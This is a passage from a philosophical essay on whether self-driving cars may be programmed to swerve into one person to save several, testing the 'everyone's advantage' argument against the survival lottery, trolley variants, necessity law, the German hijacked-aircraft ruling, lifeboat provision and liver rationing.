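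Another difficulty concerns compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why people harmed by useful but risky practices should be compensated. If a man's prospects when the rule was set fully justified the rule to him, his family seems to have no remaining complaint after it leads to his death, though most people would think they do.

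### Carrying out the rule one step at a time

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because it would allow rules that look good to everyone beforehand but monstrous when carried out. He imagined a rule for picking a few people at random and subjecting them to painful and dangerous medical experiments without their consent. If the experiments led to enough cures, everyone's prospects would improve, and nobody could object in advance. The survival lottery, in which people are selected for their organs, has the same structure.

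James thinks an ex ante contractualist can still reject forced experiments, because a person's interest in controlling his own body may matter so much that his objection should not be measured by the small chance of losing that control. Frick answers with what he calls a decomposition test. If a rule works through several voluntary actions, each action must be justifiable to every person at the time someone performs it. The random selection might pass this test, but strapping an unwilling person to a table does not, because by then his prospects are terrible and he can object to them.

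The second vaccine passes the test because doctors never have to do something to a child knowing that it will kill that child. A case from Kamm shows how small the difference can be between a policy that passes and one that fails. An ambulance service that drives fast will save many patients but occasionally hit a pedestrian because the driver cannot stop in time, and most people accept this. If the service could save still more patients by ordering drivers not to brake for pedestrians they could avoid, everyone's chances might improve again, but a driver who obeyed the order would run over somebody he could have spared.

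A self-driving car that has just detected five people ahead and one to the side has reached the stage the test is about. The yearly risks of 3 in 10,000 and 0.6 in 10,000 no longer describe anyone's situation. The person at the side will live if the car stays on course and die if it swerves, and the reverse is true for each of the five. Since all six face death, their individual objections are equally strong. Whether the swerve is justifiable now depends on whether the greater number should decide between equally strong objections, and on whether a car that stays on course kills the five or lets them die. The advantage everybody had in January does not help answer either question.

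When outcomes are less certain, the minimise-deaths rule can fail the test outright. For example, it would expose one pedestrian to a 90% risk of death to spare five others a 20% risk each. That pedestrian has a much stronger objection than any of the five, so a contractualist who compares people one at a time must side with him. A rule that passed the test at this stage would accept more expected deaths.

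A defender of the rule could answer that the test covers only voluntary actions, and that nobody acts when a car swerves. The last human decisions came when engineers released the software and an owner switched on the car, and at those moments the rule was still in everyone's interest. On this view the car is like the vaccine, which works without further decisions once a doctor has given it.

Unlike the car, the vaccine works without any information about which children it will fail. Frick would not allow a vaccine that was certain to fail a thousand children whom doctors had already identified, but, as Rüger reports, he would allow one that failed a thousand unidentified children if the test to find them was too expensive. The car's sensors have already located the person at the side, at no extra cost, and the program uses his position to steer into him. Its designers could have written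 it to use the same information to avoid him.

Treating the swerve as nobody's action would also make the test too easy to pass. A hospital could build a machine that chose people at random, seized them and experimented on them, and the staff could say that their last voluntary action was to switch it on. If this excuse fails for the hospital, it should fail for the manufacturer too. The test would then have to apply to each step of a program as if a person were carrying it out, and the minimise-deaths rule would pass only where a human driver who had the same information, but could not cite the rule, would be justified in swerving.

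## When the same argument would permit killing people for organs

The argument from everyone's advantage does not depend on how a rule kills people. If it justifies cars that swerve, it should also justify other practices that kill a few people, whom nobody can name beforehand, to save a larger number. The philosopher John Harris described such a practice in *The Survival Lottery* (1975), and most people would find it repugnant.

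### The lottery

Harris imagined two dying patients, Y, who needs a new heart, and Z, who needs new lungs. Surgeons have perfected transplants but have no spare organs. Y and Z point out that one healthy person has everything they need. When the doctors reply that they must not kill the innocent, the patients answer that they are innocent too, and have only been unlucky with their organs. They accept that doctors should not grab passers-by off the street, which would spread terror and give doctors far too much power. So they propose a scheme:

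1. Everyone receives a lottery number.
2. When two or more patients are dying for lack of organs, and natural deaths have supplied none that are suitable, their doctors apply to a central computer.
3. The computer picks a suitable donor at random.
4. The doctors kill the donor and give the organs to the patients.

Patients who had ruined their own organs by smoking or drinking would not qualify for a transplant. Harris expected officials to find a euphemism for the killing, perhaps asking citizens to "give life". He thought the scheme might save so many patients that everyone would have a better chance of reaching old age.

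To compare the lottery with the cars, suppose that 300 people in a population of a million would die each year because they couldn't get an organ. If each donor saves five patients, as in Transplant, the doctors kill 60 people a year and no patient dies waiting. Each person's yearly risk of death falls from 3 in 10,000 to 0.6 in 10,000, the same as when cars swerve instead of staying on course. If each donor saved only two patients, the doctors would kill 150 people a year and the risk would still fall by half.

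The lottery therefore satisfies every premise of the argument. Before anyone falls ill, people do not know whether the lottery will save them or kill them. If everyone is equally likely to need an organ and equally likely to be the donor, the lottery makes everyone safer, so each person has a selfish reason to accept it. Harris considered the objection that older people would need more transplants and come to dominate society, and suggested programming the computer to maintain whatever mix of ages people wanted. If benefiting everyone is enough to justify imposing a rule on the roads, it should be enough in hospitals. Anyone who accepts the swerving cars but rejects the lottery has to add a condition to the fourth premise, which allows the authorities to impose any rule that each person has reason to accept.

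### An ambulance and some trapdoors

Perhaps the lottery seems worse than the cars only because it involves surgery. In 1996, Kamm published a case that raises the same question with a vehicle instead of surgery. As Nyholm (2023) describes it in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, the programmers of a self-driving ambulance must choose between two instructions. The ambulance can always get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if that means crashing into pedestrians, or it can never crash into pedestrians to get there faster. Kamm asked whether anyone could justify the first instruction.

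This case is much closer to a machine's rule than the bystander's single choice in Switch is. The ambulance's programmers choose before anyone is ill or in the road, their instruction covers thousands of journeys, and any resident may turn out to be a patient or a pedestrian. If programming the ambulance to run people over killed ten pedestrians a year but got 50 more patients to hospital alive, every resident who was equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian would be safer. It still seems wrong to program the ambulance that way.

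Kamm sees important differences between her case and the ethics of real self-driving cars. According to Nyholm, she argued in 2020 that the people at risk in trolley cases are all equally blameless, whereas in a real crash one person may have caused the danger and so have a weaker complaint about bearing it. She also thinks that trolley cases were designed to test when a bystander may kill some innocent people to save others, and that many of the dilemmas people now discuss about cars do not test this. These differences are a good reason not to copy verdicts from trolley cases into software. But when nobody is at fault for a crash, the car's programmers still face the same kind of question as the ambulance's programmers.

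The ambulance differs from Switch both in how the victim dies and in when somebody decides. A permanent version of Footbridge separates these differences. Suppose a railway company builds trapdoors into every footbridge above its tracks. A trapdoor opens when sensors detect a runaway trolley heading for five people and a person on the bridge heavy enough to stop it. Nobody pushes anyone, and the company set the rule years earlier. If everyone is equally likely to be in any of the six positions, the trapdoors make everyone safer.

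| How the one person dies | Decision made on the spot | Rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle turns away from five people and hits him | Switch | Cars that swerve |
| A vehicle runs him over while taking five patients to hospital | A driver who refuses to brake | Kamm's ambulance |
| His body stops a trolley | Footbridge | Trapdoors |
| Surgeons take his organs | Transplant | Survival lottery |

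Moving from the middle column to the right-hand one changes the timing but not the method of killing. If pushing the man is wrong, it is hard to see how building the trapdoor a year earlier could make his death acceptable. The trapdoor is an imperfect test, because most of the people Greene questioned accepted one opened by a switch, although Kamm rejects a similar device. The organ cases are clearer. Few people who condemn the surgeon in Transplant would change their minds on learning that a computer had chosen his victim under a long-standing rule. If deciding in advance makes so little difference there, the case for letting cars swerve probably depends on how they kill people, which the argument from everyone's advantage leaves out.

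### Fear and bad habits

Many objections to the lottery concern its side effects. For example, people might live in dread of being chosen. Harris answers that the risk could be lower than the present risk of dying on the roads, which few people dread. He admits that seizing unwilling donors would be distressing, but so are the deaths of patients, and the lottery would reduce the total number of deaths.

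Fear counts more heavily against the lottery than against the cars, since a swerving car gives little warning and nobody has to seize its victim. But this objection makes the lottery wrong only as long as people mind it. If doctors could take donors painlessly in their sleep and the public got used to the practice, little of the objection would remain, yet the lottery would hardly seem better.

Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, makes a more damaging objection because he denies that the lottery would save lives in the long run. He does not object in principle to killing one person to save four. He worries that someone who loves rich food could eat freely and then replace his worn-out heart with a healthier person's. Overeating would make him no more likely to be chosen as the donor, and perhaps less likely, since surgeons have little use for damaged organs. Careful people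 would bear the risk for careless ones, everyone would have less reason to stay healthy, and more people might die than before.

Harris's exclusion of smokers and drinkers does not solve this problem. Sugar, eggs, meat, dangerous sports and stressful jobs may all contribute to organ failure, so officials would have to either stop sorting patients or regulate almost everything people do. Singer imagines that such regulation would let the Mafia make a fortune from illegal cake shops. Motor insurers can manage a milder version of the problem by charging careless drivers more, but Singer thinks people will not tolerate such waste when it raises their own chance of having to die.

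Singer's objection does not apply to the cars. A pedestrian who steps into the road without looking cannot count on having four companions with him, whose presence would make the car swerve, and he risks his own life if it does not. But the objection also applies to only some versions of the lottery. Hospitals could restrict it to patients whose organs were destroyed by an infection that strikes careful and careless people alike. Healthy habits would then be as worthwhile as before, and the lottery would still make everyone safer. It would still seem wrong, so incentives cannot be the main reason for rejecting it.

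### The ban on using people

A ban on using people as means rules out the lottery and the trapdoors, which need their victims' bodies, but allows the cars to swerve. Harris's patients reply that they do not want the donor to die, only to have a couple of his organs, and that they would be delighted with artificial ones that worked just as well. This may answer the charge that they intend his death, but not the charge that they are using him, since they are still using his body.

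The ban draws the line where most people want it, but it undermines the argument from everyone's advantage. Everyone would be safer without the ban, so its purpose can't be to reduce each person's risk of death. It must protect something that a person can insist on even when giving it up would improve his chance of survival. The man beside the road can then ask why he can't insist on protection from swerving cars in the same way. To answer him, a defender of the cars has to explain why killing by swerving is less objectionable than killing for organs, which the figures for each person's risk can't show.

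The ban also fails to rule out the ambulance's action, because the ambulance makes no use of the pedestrians it runs over and would reach the hospital sooner without them. Kamm's principle of permissible harm could fill this gap. It would forbid the ambulance to run people over, because the drive is only a means of saving the patients and kills the pedestrians directly, like the bomb that stops the trolley. It would allow the swerve, as it allows turning the trolley, although the tractor case showed that the principle also gives the wrong answer in some cases.

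In *The Trolley Problem and Aggression*, Kamm (2016) considers Guido Pincione's proposal that turning the trolley must be in everyone's interest beforehand and must also kill in the way her principle allows. This proposal would exclude the lottery, the trapdoors and the ambulance.

Kamm doubts that even both requirements are enough. Suppose a trolley is about to kill eight people, and a bystander can turn it either onto one person or onto an empty road. If it goes onto the road, it will block the only route the bystander could take to save five other people from a different danger. Kamm thinks he should block the road and let the five die. Before the event, everyone has reason to prefer a policy of hitting the one person, because one person would die instead of five, and the trolley would kill that person just as it does in Switch. Kamm argues that turning a threat away from people differs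 from killing someone to preserve a means of saving people. Her verdict is less secure than the one about the surgeon, and someone who would turn the trolley in Switch may not share it. But if she is right, a car may sometimes have to choose the option with more deaths, even when the alternative would kill in an acceptable way and everyone would benefit from a rule requiring it.

She also thinks that a forbidden method can become permissible when it replaces something worse. It would be wrong to topple a man off a bridge to save five people, even if the fall would only paralyse his legs. But if someone is about to kill that same man by turning the trolley onto him, which is permissible, they may topple him instead. A program that began by discarding every plan that uses a person would rule out this option and kill him.

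### People who were already in danger

Another reply is that the lottery endangers healthy people when it could pick a donor from among the dying. In Transplant, for example, the surgeon could kill the patient who needs a heart and use his lungs and kidneys to save the other four. One person would die, as when the surgeon kills the healthy young man, but nobody outside the ward would be at risk.

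Harris's patients object that this would treat sick people's lives as less valuable than healthy people's. They also deny that the sick are going to die anyway, because the lottery would save them. But the lottery can save them only if it is allowed, and the patients are still trying to prove that it should be.

If this reply succeeds, it also counts against many swerves, because a man on the pavement is as safe as a healthy donor until the car turns towards him. The danger traffic poses to everyone who goes out does not distinguish him from the donor, since disease endangers everyone too. Nyholm reports that Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White think self-driving cars should be guided by a distinction they find in Foot's and Thomson's early papers, between people who are involved in a dangerous situation and people who are not. On this view, a car already skidding into a group of six would be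 permitted to steer so that it hits one of them instead of the other five, but not necessarily to leave the road and hit somebody else.

Kamm has an example from war that supports this kind of protection. A missile is about to kill a hundred civilians, and their country can save them only by diverting it to a neutral country, where it will kill twenty. She thinks diverting it is impermissible. If pavements are like neutral territory, it is not permissible either for a car to drive onto one to reduce the number of deaths.

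A more promising difference is that a car with failed brakes will itself kill the five if it continues, whereas disease is killing the patients. On Foot's account, the car may kill one instead of five, but the surgeon may not operate. Harris thinks that merely appealing to the difference between killing and letting die begs the question, since his patients argue that failing to save them is also killing them. Woollard's account answers this by explaining the difference in terms of what it takes for people's bodies to be their own. But Foot's account would also let the railway company open a trapdoor to stop one of its own trolleys, so it still needs a limit on how people may be saved. If Foot's account does justify the swerve, it does so without relying on what benefited everyone beforehand.

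### Refusing to be the one

Harris considers self-defence the most promising objection to the lottery. The scheme would oblige people to give up their lives for others, and anyone who ran away when their number came up would count as a murderer. But Harris finds it paradoxical to invoke self-defence against a scheme that would help people live longer. The patients in his example add that they have a right to defend themselves too.

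Kamm thinks the workman on the side track may send the trolley back if he can, even if it then kills the five or the bystander who turned it. The five would be no worse off than if nobody had turned it. The same seems true of a donor chosen by lottery, since his escape would leave the patients no worse off than if there had been no lottery. Kamm points out that an advantage to everyone cannot explain why the workman may do this, because a rule that let people send trolleys back would raise everyone's risk.

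Self-defence therefore does not clearly separate the lottery from the cars. Suppose pedestrians could carry a device that makes approaching cars steer back towards the people they were avoiding. If Kamm is right about the workman, a pedestrian may presumably use it. But if everyone carried one, no car could save five people by steering into one. The authorities would have to ban the device to keep saving the five, and pedestrians would then be in much the same position as donors who are forbidden to resist.

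Singer suggests running the lottery as a voluntary mutual benefit society, in which only members could receive organs or be required to provide them. He thinks members who understood the terms could hardly call their selection unfair. This would be a considerable improvement, though it is hard to believe that surgeons could hold down a member who had changed his mind. Singer's lottery is easier to defend on grounds of consent than the rule for cars, because that rule would also apply to pedestrians who never agreed to it.

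### Whether the lottery is right after all

Harris thinks people may be wrong to reject the lottery. He imagines space travellers discovering a society that has adopted it, whose members live longer and regard anyone who resists as a killer. He thinks the travellers could respect this society's morality, and that it would not be obviously more barbaric than ours. He suggests that what we call conscience might be squeamishness that lets people die. He leaves open whether we would still trust our intuitions if we could see the lottery working.

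This answer keeps the argument for cars by accepting the lottery as well. It is consistent, and Harris is right that rejecting the lottery leaves patients to die. But the people in his imagined society would have grown up with it, and familiarity can make people comfortable even with bad institutions, so their approval would be weak evidence that the lottery is right. Harris allows that our confidence in the intuition against killing the donor may be the only reply to his patients. Even so, it seems more reasonable to doubt the argument from everyone's advantage than to kill the donor, because it is much less certain that everyone's advantage is enough to justify a rule than that doctors may not kill a healthy man for his organs.

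In 2020 Harris criticised self-driving cars that would target some people rather than others. Nyholm reports that Harris found it highly problematic for cars to make judgements about who lives or dies, and wanted society to settle such matters by slow legal and moral deliberation. This need not contradict his defence of the lottery, in which the computer draws a number without judging anybody. A car following the minimise-deaths rule does not judge people's merits either, but it targets whoever is alone instead of choosing at random.

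## Emergencies, excuses and rules written beforehand

Many people would reject a law that made cars swerve into pedestrians, but would not want to imprison a driver who swerved into one person while trying to miss five. Lawyers can explain this by distinguishing a justification from an excuse. A justified act is not wrong, as when someone injures an attacker in self-defence. An excused act is wrong, but the person who did it is not to blame, as when a bank clerk gives a robber the customers' money at gunpoint.

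An excuse depends on the state of the person who acted, such as fear or ignorance, so it gives nobody else permission to do the same thing. A justification depends on the act and its circumstances. Anyone in those circumstances may rely on it, and a legislature can write it into a statute beforehand.

### Judging people afterwards

In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler described a driver who cannot stop in time. The people ahead of him and on both sides cannot get out of the way, so he can only choose whom he kills. Kohler wrote that a court could "certainly not" punish the driver for killing the person he steered into, when somebody else would have died if he had driven straight on.

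In 1951 another German criminal lawyer, Hans Welzel, imagined a goods wagon that breaks loose on a steep mountain line and races towards a passenger train standing in a station. A railway official sees it coming and switches the points at the last minute, diverting it onto the only siding. As he expected, it kills three workers unloading another wagon there. Welzel thought that the official was not culpable. Welzel posed the case because German courts had been trying doctors who had helped select psychiatric patients for the Nazi killing programme and who said they had done so to save as many of the others as they could.

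The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair warns against treating either answer as advice to programmers. Kohler and Welzel asked whether a court should punish one man for something he had already done. Someone can agree that the official deserves no punishment and still object to the railway company printing an instruction to divert runaway wagons towards the smaller group.

English judges faced a real case in 1884. Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens were adrift in a small boat with another man and a cabin boy after their yacht sank. After many days without food, the boy fell sick, and Dudley and Stephens killed him to eat. A ship later rescued the survivors. At trial the two men argued that they would otherwise have starved, but the court convicted them of murder. Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, asked who could measure the comparative value of lives, and admitted that judges sometimes have to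 set a standard they could not meet themselves. The Crown then commuted the death sentence to six months in prison, which showed the men mercy for what they had been through but left the rule against killing unchanged.

### The missing excuse

If people forgive a killing in an emergency mainly because of the state the killer was in, a rule for machines cannot benefit from their forgiveness. The argument goes like this:

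1. When someone kills one person to save several in an emergency, we often excuse him because he was under extreme pressure or had no time to think.
2. The programmers and legislators who write a rule for machines have time to think and are not under that pressure.
3. So they do not have this excuse for the deaths their rule will cause (from 1 and 2).
4. They have no other excuse either.
5. Anyone who knowingly causes a death and has no excuse is to blame for it unless he has a justification.
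6. So the people who write the rule are to blame for the deaths unless they can justify the rule (from 3, 4 and 5).

The fourth premise seems true. Programmers know that some people will die under their rule, so they can't plead ignorance, and nobody is forcing them to write it.

Goodall, a transport researcher, illustrates the second premise with an imaginary lawsuit set in 2034. A drunken man trips on the pavement and falls in front of a driverless car, which kills him. If a person had been driving, everyone would have called it an accident, because no reasonable driver could have swerved in time. The man's family sues the manufacturer, arguing that although the car could not brake in time, it could have crossed the double yellow line and steered around him. The manufacturer cannot use the limits of human reactions as a defence, because its engineers had years to decide what the car would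 do.

The argument seems sound, but it shows only that nobody can defend a rule for cars by pointing out that a court would let Kohler's driver go free. The rule may still be justified on other grounds.

### Necessity without panic

Defenders of pre-set rules can reply that the justification for choosing the lesser evil never depended on panic. In Mouse's Case (1608), a storm threatened to sink a river barge, and the passengers would have drowned if nobody had thrown the cargo overboard. One passenger threw out a box containing £113, and its owner, Mouse, sued him. The court decided for the passenger. Saving everyone's lives justified the loss of the box however frightened he was, and would have justified it equally if he had made the decision calmly the evening before.

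Fire brigades and lifeboat crews also write their procedures in calm conditions, because frightened people decide badly, and flood engineers choose years ahead which fields they will flood to save a town. People don't distrust these plans just because the planners had time to think. But the plans mostly direct help or sacrifice property, and it is much harder to show that necessity can justify killing.

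The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio has looked to the English and American law of necessity for guidance on programming cars. Some courts treat necessity as an excuse for people whose fear has overwhelmed their will. This fits the passengers who forced a man off a rope ladder during the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987 because he was blocking their way to safety. It does not fit a doctor who carefully weighs a treatment for a patient unable to consent. Santoni de Sio points out that if necessity were only an excuse for people under pressure, it could never cover a programmed car. However, English judges have allowed at least one carefully considered killing.

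That case concerned the conjoined twins Gracie and Rosie Attard. Gracie's body was keeping Rosie alive, and doctors expected both girls to die within about six months if they stayed joined. An operation would give Gracie a 94% chance of survival and would certainly kill Rosie. The Court of Appeal authorised it, and one of the judges, Lord Justice Brooke, relied on necessity. Santoni de Sio picks out three features of the decision: Rosie was preventing Gracie's survival through no fault of her own, she would soon have died anyway, and a public authority gave its permission after hearing from experts.

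Few crashes have features like these, so Santoni de Sio invents a pile-up that will send six vehicles off a high bridge unless a self-driving car pushes one of them over the edge first. He concludes that it seems unacceptable to program cars to systematically hit people who would otherwise have stayed out of the crash. He doubts that anyone can compare the values of different lives, and thinks the law gives a bystander's right to life more force than other people's requests for rescue.

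Geoff Keeling objects that consequentialists accept neither of these reasons and so will not accept a conclusion that depends on them. He proposes to take from the law only the conditions under which necessity justifies harm, and he expresses these in a restricted Pareto principle. Under a Pareto principle, an option is preferable if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Separating the twins came close to this, since it saved Gracie's life but shortened Rosie's by a few months. A car would fully meet this condition if it were about to kill six people and could turn so that it killed only one of those six.

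Keeling argues that consequentialists, contractualists and believers in constraints can all accept his principle, which makes it a much safer basis for a program than the minimise-deaths rule. But he offers it only as a partial answer. It does not support throwing the lever in Switch or diverting Welzel's wagon, because the people on the side track would otherwise have lived.

### Shooting down a hijacked aircraft

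The German parliament wrote a rule in advance for killing people who would probably have died anyway. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The police evacuated the city centre before it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed. Parliament passed the Aviation Security Act of 2005 in response to this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 14(3) allowed the air force to shoot down an aircraft if circumstances indicated that someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could avert the danger. The air force first had to try warning and diverting the aircraft, and only the defence minister or a deputy could give the order to shoot.

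Six people, including frequent flyers, complained that the state might one day kill them under this provision. The Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* for two reasons. First, the constitution lets the federal government send soldiers to help in a disaster but not use military weapons there. Second, shooting down innocent passengers and crew violates their right to life and their human dignity. They are helpless and cannot escape, and the judges held that the state treats them as objects when it alone decides that they will die so that others can live. According to Lepsius, a commentator on the case, the question was whether concerns about security may override individual lives, and the court's answer was "definitely not".

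The judges rejected several defences of the law. They called the idea that passengers consent to their deaths by boarding an "entirely preposterous fiction". They also rejected the argument that the passengers are doomed anyway, because the constitution protects a life equally however little of it is left. They accepted that the state must protect people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows. They did not object on grounds of dignity to shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only attackers, because attackers are responsible for the danger and can end it at any time.

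The second of these replies conflicts with the Pareto principle in its simplest form. If the passengers have only minutes left, shooting down the plane saves the people on the ground and takes very little from the passengers. Consequentialists and many other people would find the court's position hard to believe. But the judges also doubted that a minister would ever know enough to say that the passengers were doomed. Pilots and cabin crew had explained that interceptors can't get very close, that messages between the cabin, the cockpit and the ground are unreliable, and that the situation can change within seconds.

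The minimise-deaths rule could require the air force to shoot down a plane whose passengers would probably survive. Suppose a plane with 100 people on board might crash into a building with 1,000 people inside. If shooting it down harms nobody on the ground, 100 people die. If the air force leaves it alone, 1,100 people die with probability p. The rule favours shooting whenever p is above 100/1,100, or about 9%, so the air force would have to destroy a plane that was 90% likely to land safely.

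The Federal Constitutional Court decided only that parliament may not authorise the killing of passengers on a hijacked airliner or classify it as lawful. It left open whether a pilot who shot down the airliner anyway would be guilty of a crime. Under the statute, the state could lawfully have killed anyone who boarded a plane if hijackers took control of it. Excusing one pilot afterwards would not change passengers' rights, and a pilot who fired would know that he might be held responsible.

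This distinction is hard to maintain once officials can count on the excuse. In 2007 the German defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would order a plane shot down despite the judgment, and appealed to a kind of emergency that the statutes do not cover. When a minister announces an excuse in advance, it works much like the authorisation the court struck down.

Parliament can forbid a human pilot to fire, and a court can still forgive him if he disobeys because 50,000 people are in the stadium below. If programmers forbid an automated defence system to fire, it will not fire even then. A legislature that regulates machines therefore has to decide about extreme cases when it writes the rule, because it cannot rely on somebody's conscience and a lenient court to make exceptions later.

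The court's reasoning would apply to many rules for cars. The judges wrote that the state kills the passengers "as a means to save others", but the state does not use them in the sense that matters in Footbridge, since a missile would stop an empty plane just as well. Their objection to treating people as objects must therefore extend to people who are merely in the way. A pedestrian in the path of a swerving car is as helpless as the passengers, and somebody else has decided that he will die. He also has a stronger complaint than they do, because he would have lived if the car had stayed on course.

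### The Moscow theatre siege

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011) shows how differently judges can treat a decision officials made during a crisis. In October 2002 heavily armed separatists took several hundred people hostage in a Moscow theatre and threatened to blow it up. After three days Russian forces filled the hall with a gas meant to make everyone unconscious, then stormed the building. The explosives did not go off, but more than a hundred hostages died, most from the effects of the gas.

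States may normally use lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary, but the European Court of Human Rights relaxed this standard for the assault. The siege had surprised the authorities, who had little time and did not control the building. The court found that they had every reason to think an assault was the "lesser evil". It also distinguished the gas from the missile in the German case. The gas was dangerous, but it was not meant to kill, and it left the hostages a high chance of survival if the rescue went well.

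The judges applied a stricter standard to the evacuation and medical care, where the authorities had more time and control. They found that the poor planning and conduct of this stage violated the right to life, as did the official investigation.

This decision does little to excuse programmers. The judges were lenient about the assault because nobody could have prepared for such a crisis, and they thought detailed regulations would probably have been of limited use. Someone who writes a rule for cars is more like the officials who could have arranged the ambulances in advance.

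The point about survival is more useful, because many of a car's options risk a death that is far from certain. Exposing one person to a 10% risk of death to spare five others a much larger risk is like using the gas, while driving into someone who will almost certainly die is like firing the missile. But the comparison with the gas is imperfect even at 10%, because the hostages were already in danger and the assault was meant to save them, whereas a pedestrian on the pavement gains nothing from the swerve.

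### Whether traffic is different

Kirchmair thinks the hijacked plane is a misleading model for traffic, partly because outcomes in traffic are less certain. Shooting down an airliner is a deliberate killing, but a car that turns usually only changes the probabilities of collision and injury. Its sensors may be able to count the people on each side, but it will probably be some time before they can predict who would survive being hit. His other main reason is that the argument from everyone's advantage suits traffic, where all road users face a similar risk, whereas the passengers on a hijacked plane and the spectators in a stadium do not share one danger.

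The appeal to uncertainty is less important than it looks. Kirchmair also suggests that the state's duty to protect life might favour the larger group even when the person in the smaller group is almost certain to die. In that case, uncertainty hardly distinguishes the swerve from the missile.

The shared-risk argument applies to the hijacked plane better than he allows. Most people who fly spend far more time on the ground, where a hijacked plane could hit them. If the authorities could identify such planes reliably, shooting them down would shorten the passengers' lives by a few minutes and save many people below, so the law would make everyone safer, including frequent flyers. The German judges' reasoning about dignity would still forbid it. Under that reasoning, shared risk alone isn't enough to justify swerving cars either, so anyone who finds shared risk convincing should probably conclude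 that the judges were wrong about planes whose passengers are certain to die.

Kirchmair argues more convincingly that legislators cannot avoid responsibility by staying silent. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life, so a state that orders cars to stay on course has to justify the deaths of the larger group. If a state leaves the question open, as Germany's law on autonomous driving does, manufacturers decide. But the duty to protect life does not settle which means are acceptable, as the German judges held.

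### What counts as an emergency

An emergency has three features. It is urgent, so there is no time to consult anyone or check the facts. It is unforeseen, so nobody had a proper chance to prepare. And it leaves no less harmful way to prevent the loss. The cases so far differ in how many of these features they have.

| Decision | Urgent | Unforeseen | No alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welzel's official switches the points | Yes | Yes | Yes |
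| Dudley and Stephens kill the boy | Within days | Yes | Doubtful, since a ship might come |
| Russian forces storm the theatre | Within days | Yes | Probably |
| Judges authorise separating the twins | Within months | No | Yes |
| Parliament allows the shooting-down of planes | No | No | Not when it passes the law |
| A company sets a rule for crashes | No | No | Not when it sets the rule |

A manufacturer with a million cars on the road cannot foresee any particular crash, but it can expect some of the cars to face a forced choice eventually. Its engineers write the rule for such emergencies beforehand, when they are not facing one themselves.

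The twins' case shows that a decision can be justified without being sudden or unforeseen. People who write a rule in advance have to justify different things depending on the position of those it affects, and that position varies widely among rules described as being for emergencies.

A lifeboat service that tells its crews to go to the larger group has written a rule for emergencies. Everyone the rule affects is already in danger, so the case for choosing the lesser evil applies directly. The rule is probably better because someone wrote it calmly, before an emergency.

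A rule that sends a car onto the pavement to avoid five people in the road endangers someone who was safe. The emergency threatens the five, and its urgency does not explain why someone outside it should be harmed to save them. Whoever writes the rule has to show why the man on the pavement loses his claim not to be harmed. Having more time to draft the rule makes this easier to think about, but does not justify harming him.

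Other rules distribute danger or help routinely. A hospital may have fewer kidneys than patients every week, and a car designer has to decide how much room a car must leave each time it passes a cyclist. Neither case is an emergency, so the people who make these rules cannot appeal to urgency or surprise. Because the problem is permanent, they should be able to explain why nobody has reduced it, as well as how they have shared out the burden.

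### More lifeboats

Nyholm describes a 2001 lecture in which the novelist Dorothy Allison discussed a choice between sending the only lifeboat to five people and sending it to one. She refused to answer. She found it immoral to think about the problem in those terms, and said the only proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. The philosopher Allen Wood agrees with her. He thinks that in many trolley cases there is no determinate answer to what the agent should do, and that the real moral issue is how anyone let the situation arise.

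The history of lifeboats supports Allison. In 1912 the *Titanic* had lifeboat places for only about half of the people on board, which was more than the regulations required. No rule about who should get a place could have added more places. Two years later an international convention required ships to carry enough lifeboat places for everyone on board.

For cars, the equivalent of more lifeboats is lower speeds near crossings, better brakes, longer following distances and barriers beside busy pavements. These measures prevent forced choices without sacrificing anyone, and engineers will probably save many more people by working on them than by refining a rule for swerving. The objection also weakens any later appeal to necessity. If a company sells a car that drives too fast to stop for people the company could have expected it to meet, it can hardly defend a death by saying that the car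 had no alternative by then. Before using a rule for forced choices, a company should have to show what it did to make them rare.

But Allison's answer does not help a crew that has one boat and hears two calls for help. It may be true that somebody should have bought another boat, and that may be a good reason to dismiss the head of the service later, but the crew still has to choose which call to answer. If Wood is right that there is no determinate answer, they may choose either. A programmer can't leave the choice indeterminate, because the machine will do something. Even a coin toss is a rule, and when the groups are very unequal, it abandons the much larger one half the time.

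More boats also cost money. Suppose a coastguard's tenth boat saves five people a year, but an eleventh would save only one person every ten years and would cost as much as an ambulance that saves three people a year. The money should probably go to the ambulance. The coastguard would then be deliberately leaving some forced choices in place, because the money needed to remove them would save more lives elsewhere. Hospitals face the same limit with ventilators, since a bad enough epidemic will use up however many they buy.

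## Rules for rationing medical treatment

The United Kingdom does not have enough donated livers for everyone who needs one. According to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, about 700 people are on the waiting list, and 69 died in a single year while waiting. A computer ranks the patients for most of these organs, using a formula that doctors and statisticians settled years in advance. The formula helps decide who lives as a matter of routine rather than in a sudden emergency. Many patients have complained about it, but hardly anyone objects to the use of a formula.

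### Sharing out a liver and taking it back

Part of the reason is that a transplant service kills none of the patients it passes over. Woollard's account protects people's own bodies, and a dead stranger's liver is not yet part of any patient's body. Everyone on the waiting list is also already in danger, unlike the healthy donor in Harris's survival lottery.

The difference between passing over a patient and killing one matters a great deal, as an invented case shows. Suppose surgeons gave Ruth a liver in March. In June a man and a small child arrive who will both die unless they can share that same liver, as an adult and a child sometimes can. If they had arrived before the transplant, most people would have wanted them to have the liver instead of Ruth. Nobody thinks the surgeons may take it back now that it is part of her. Yet the minimise-deaths rule favours taking it back, because one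 person would die and two would live, just as in March.

People therefore seem to accept organ rationing largely because no patient has a prior right to a donated organ. But that does not settle who should get one. Selling livers to the highest bidder would not kill anyone either. Patients who miss out can still object that the rule gave their claims too little weight, even though nobody sacrificed them.

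### How the liver score works

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. Until then it had offered each liver to a transplant centre near the donor, whose doctors chose a patient, mainly by need. The new scheme covers livers from donors whose brains have stopped working while a ventilator keeps their hearts beating. The centres still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped.

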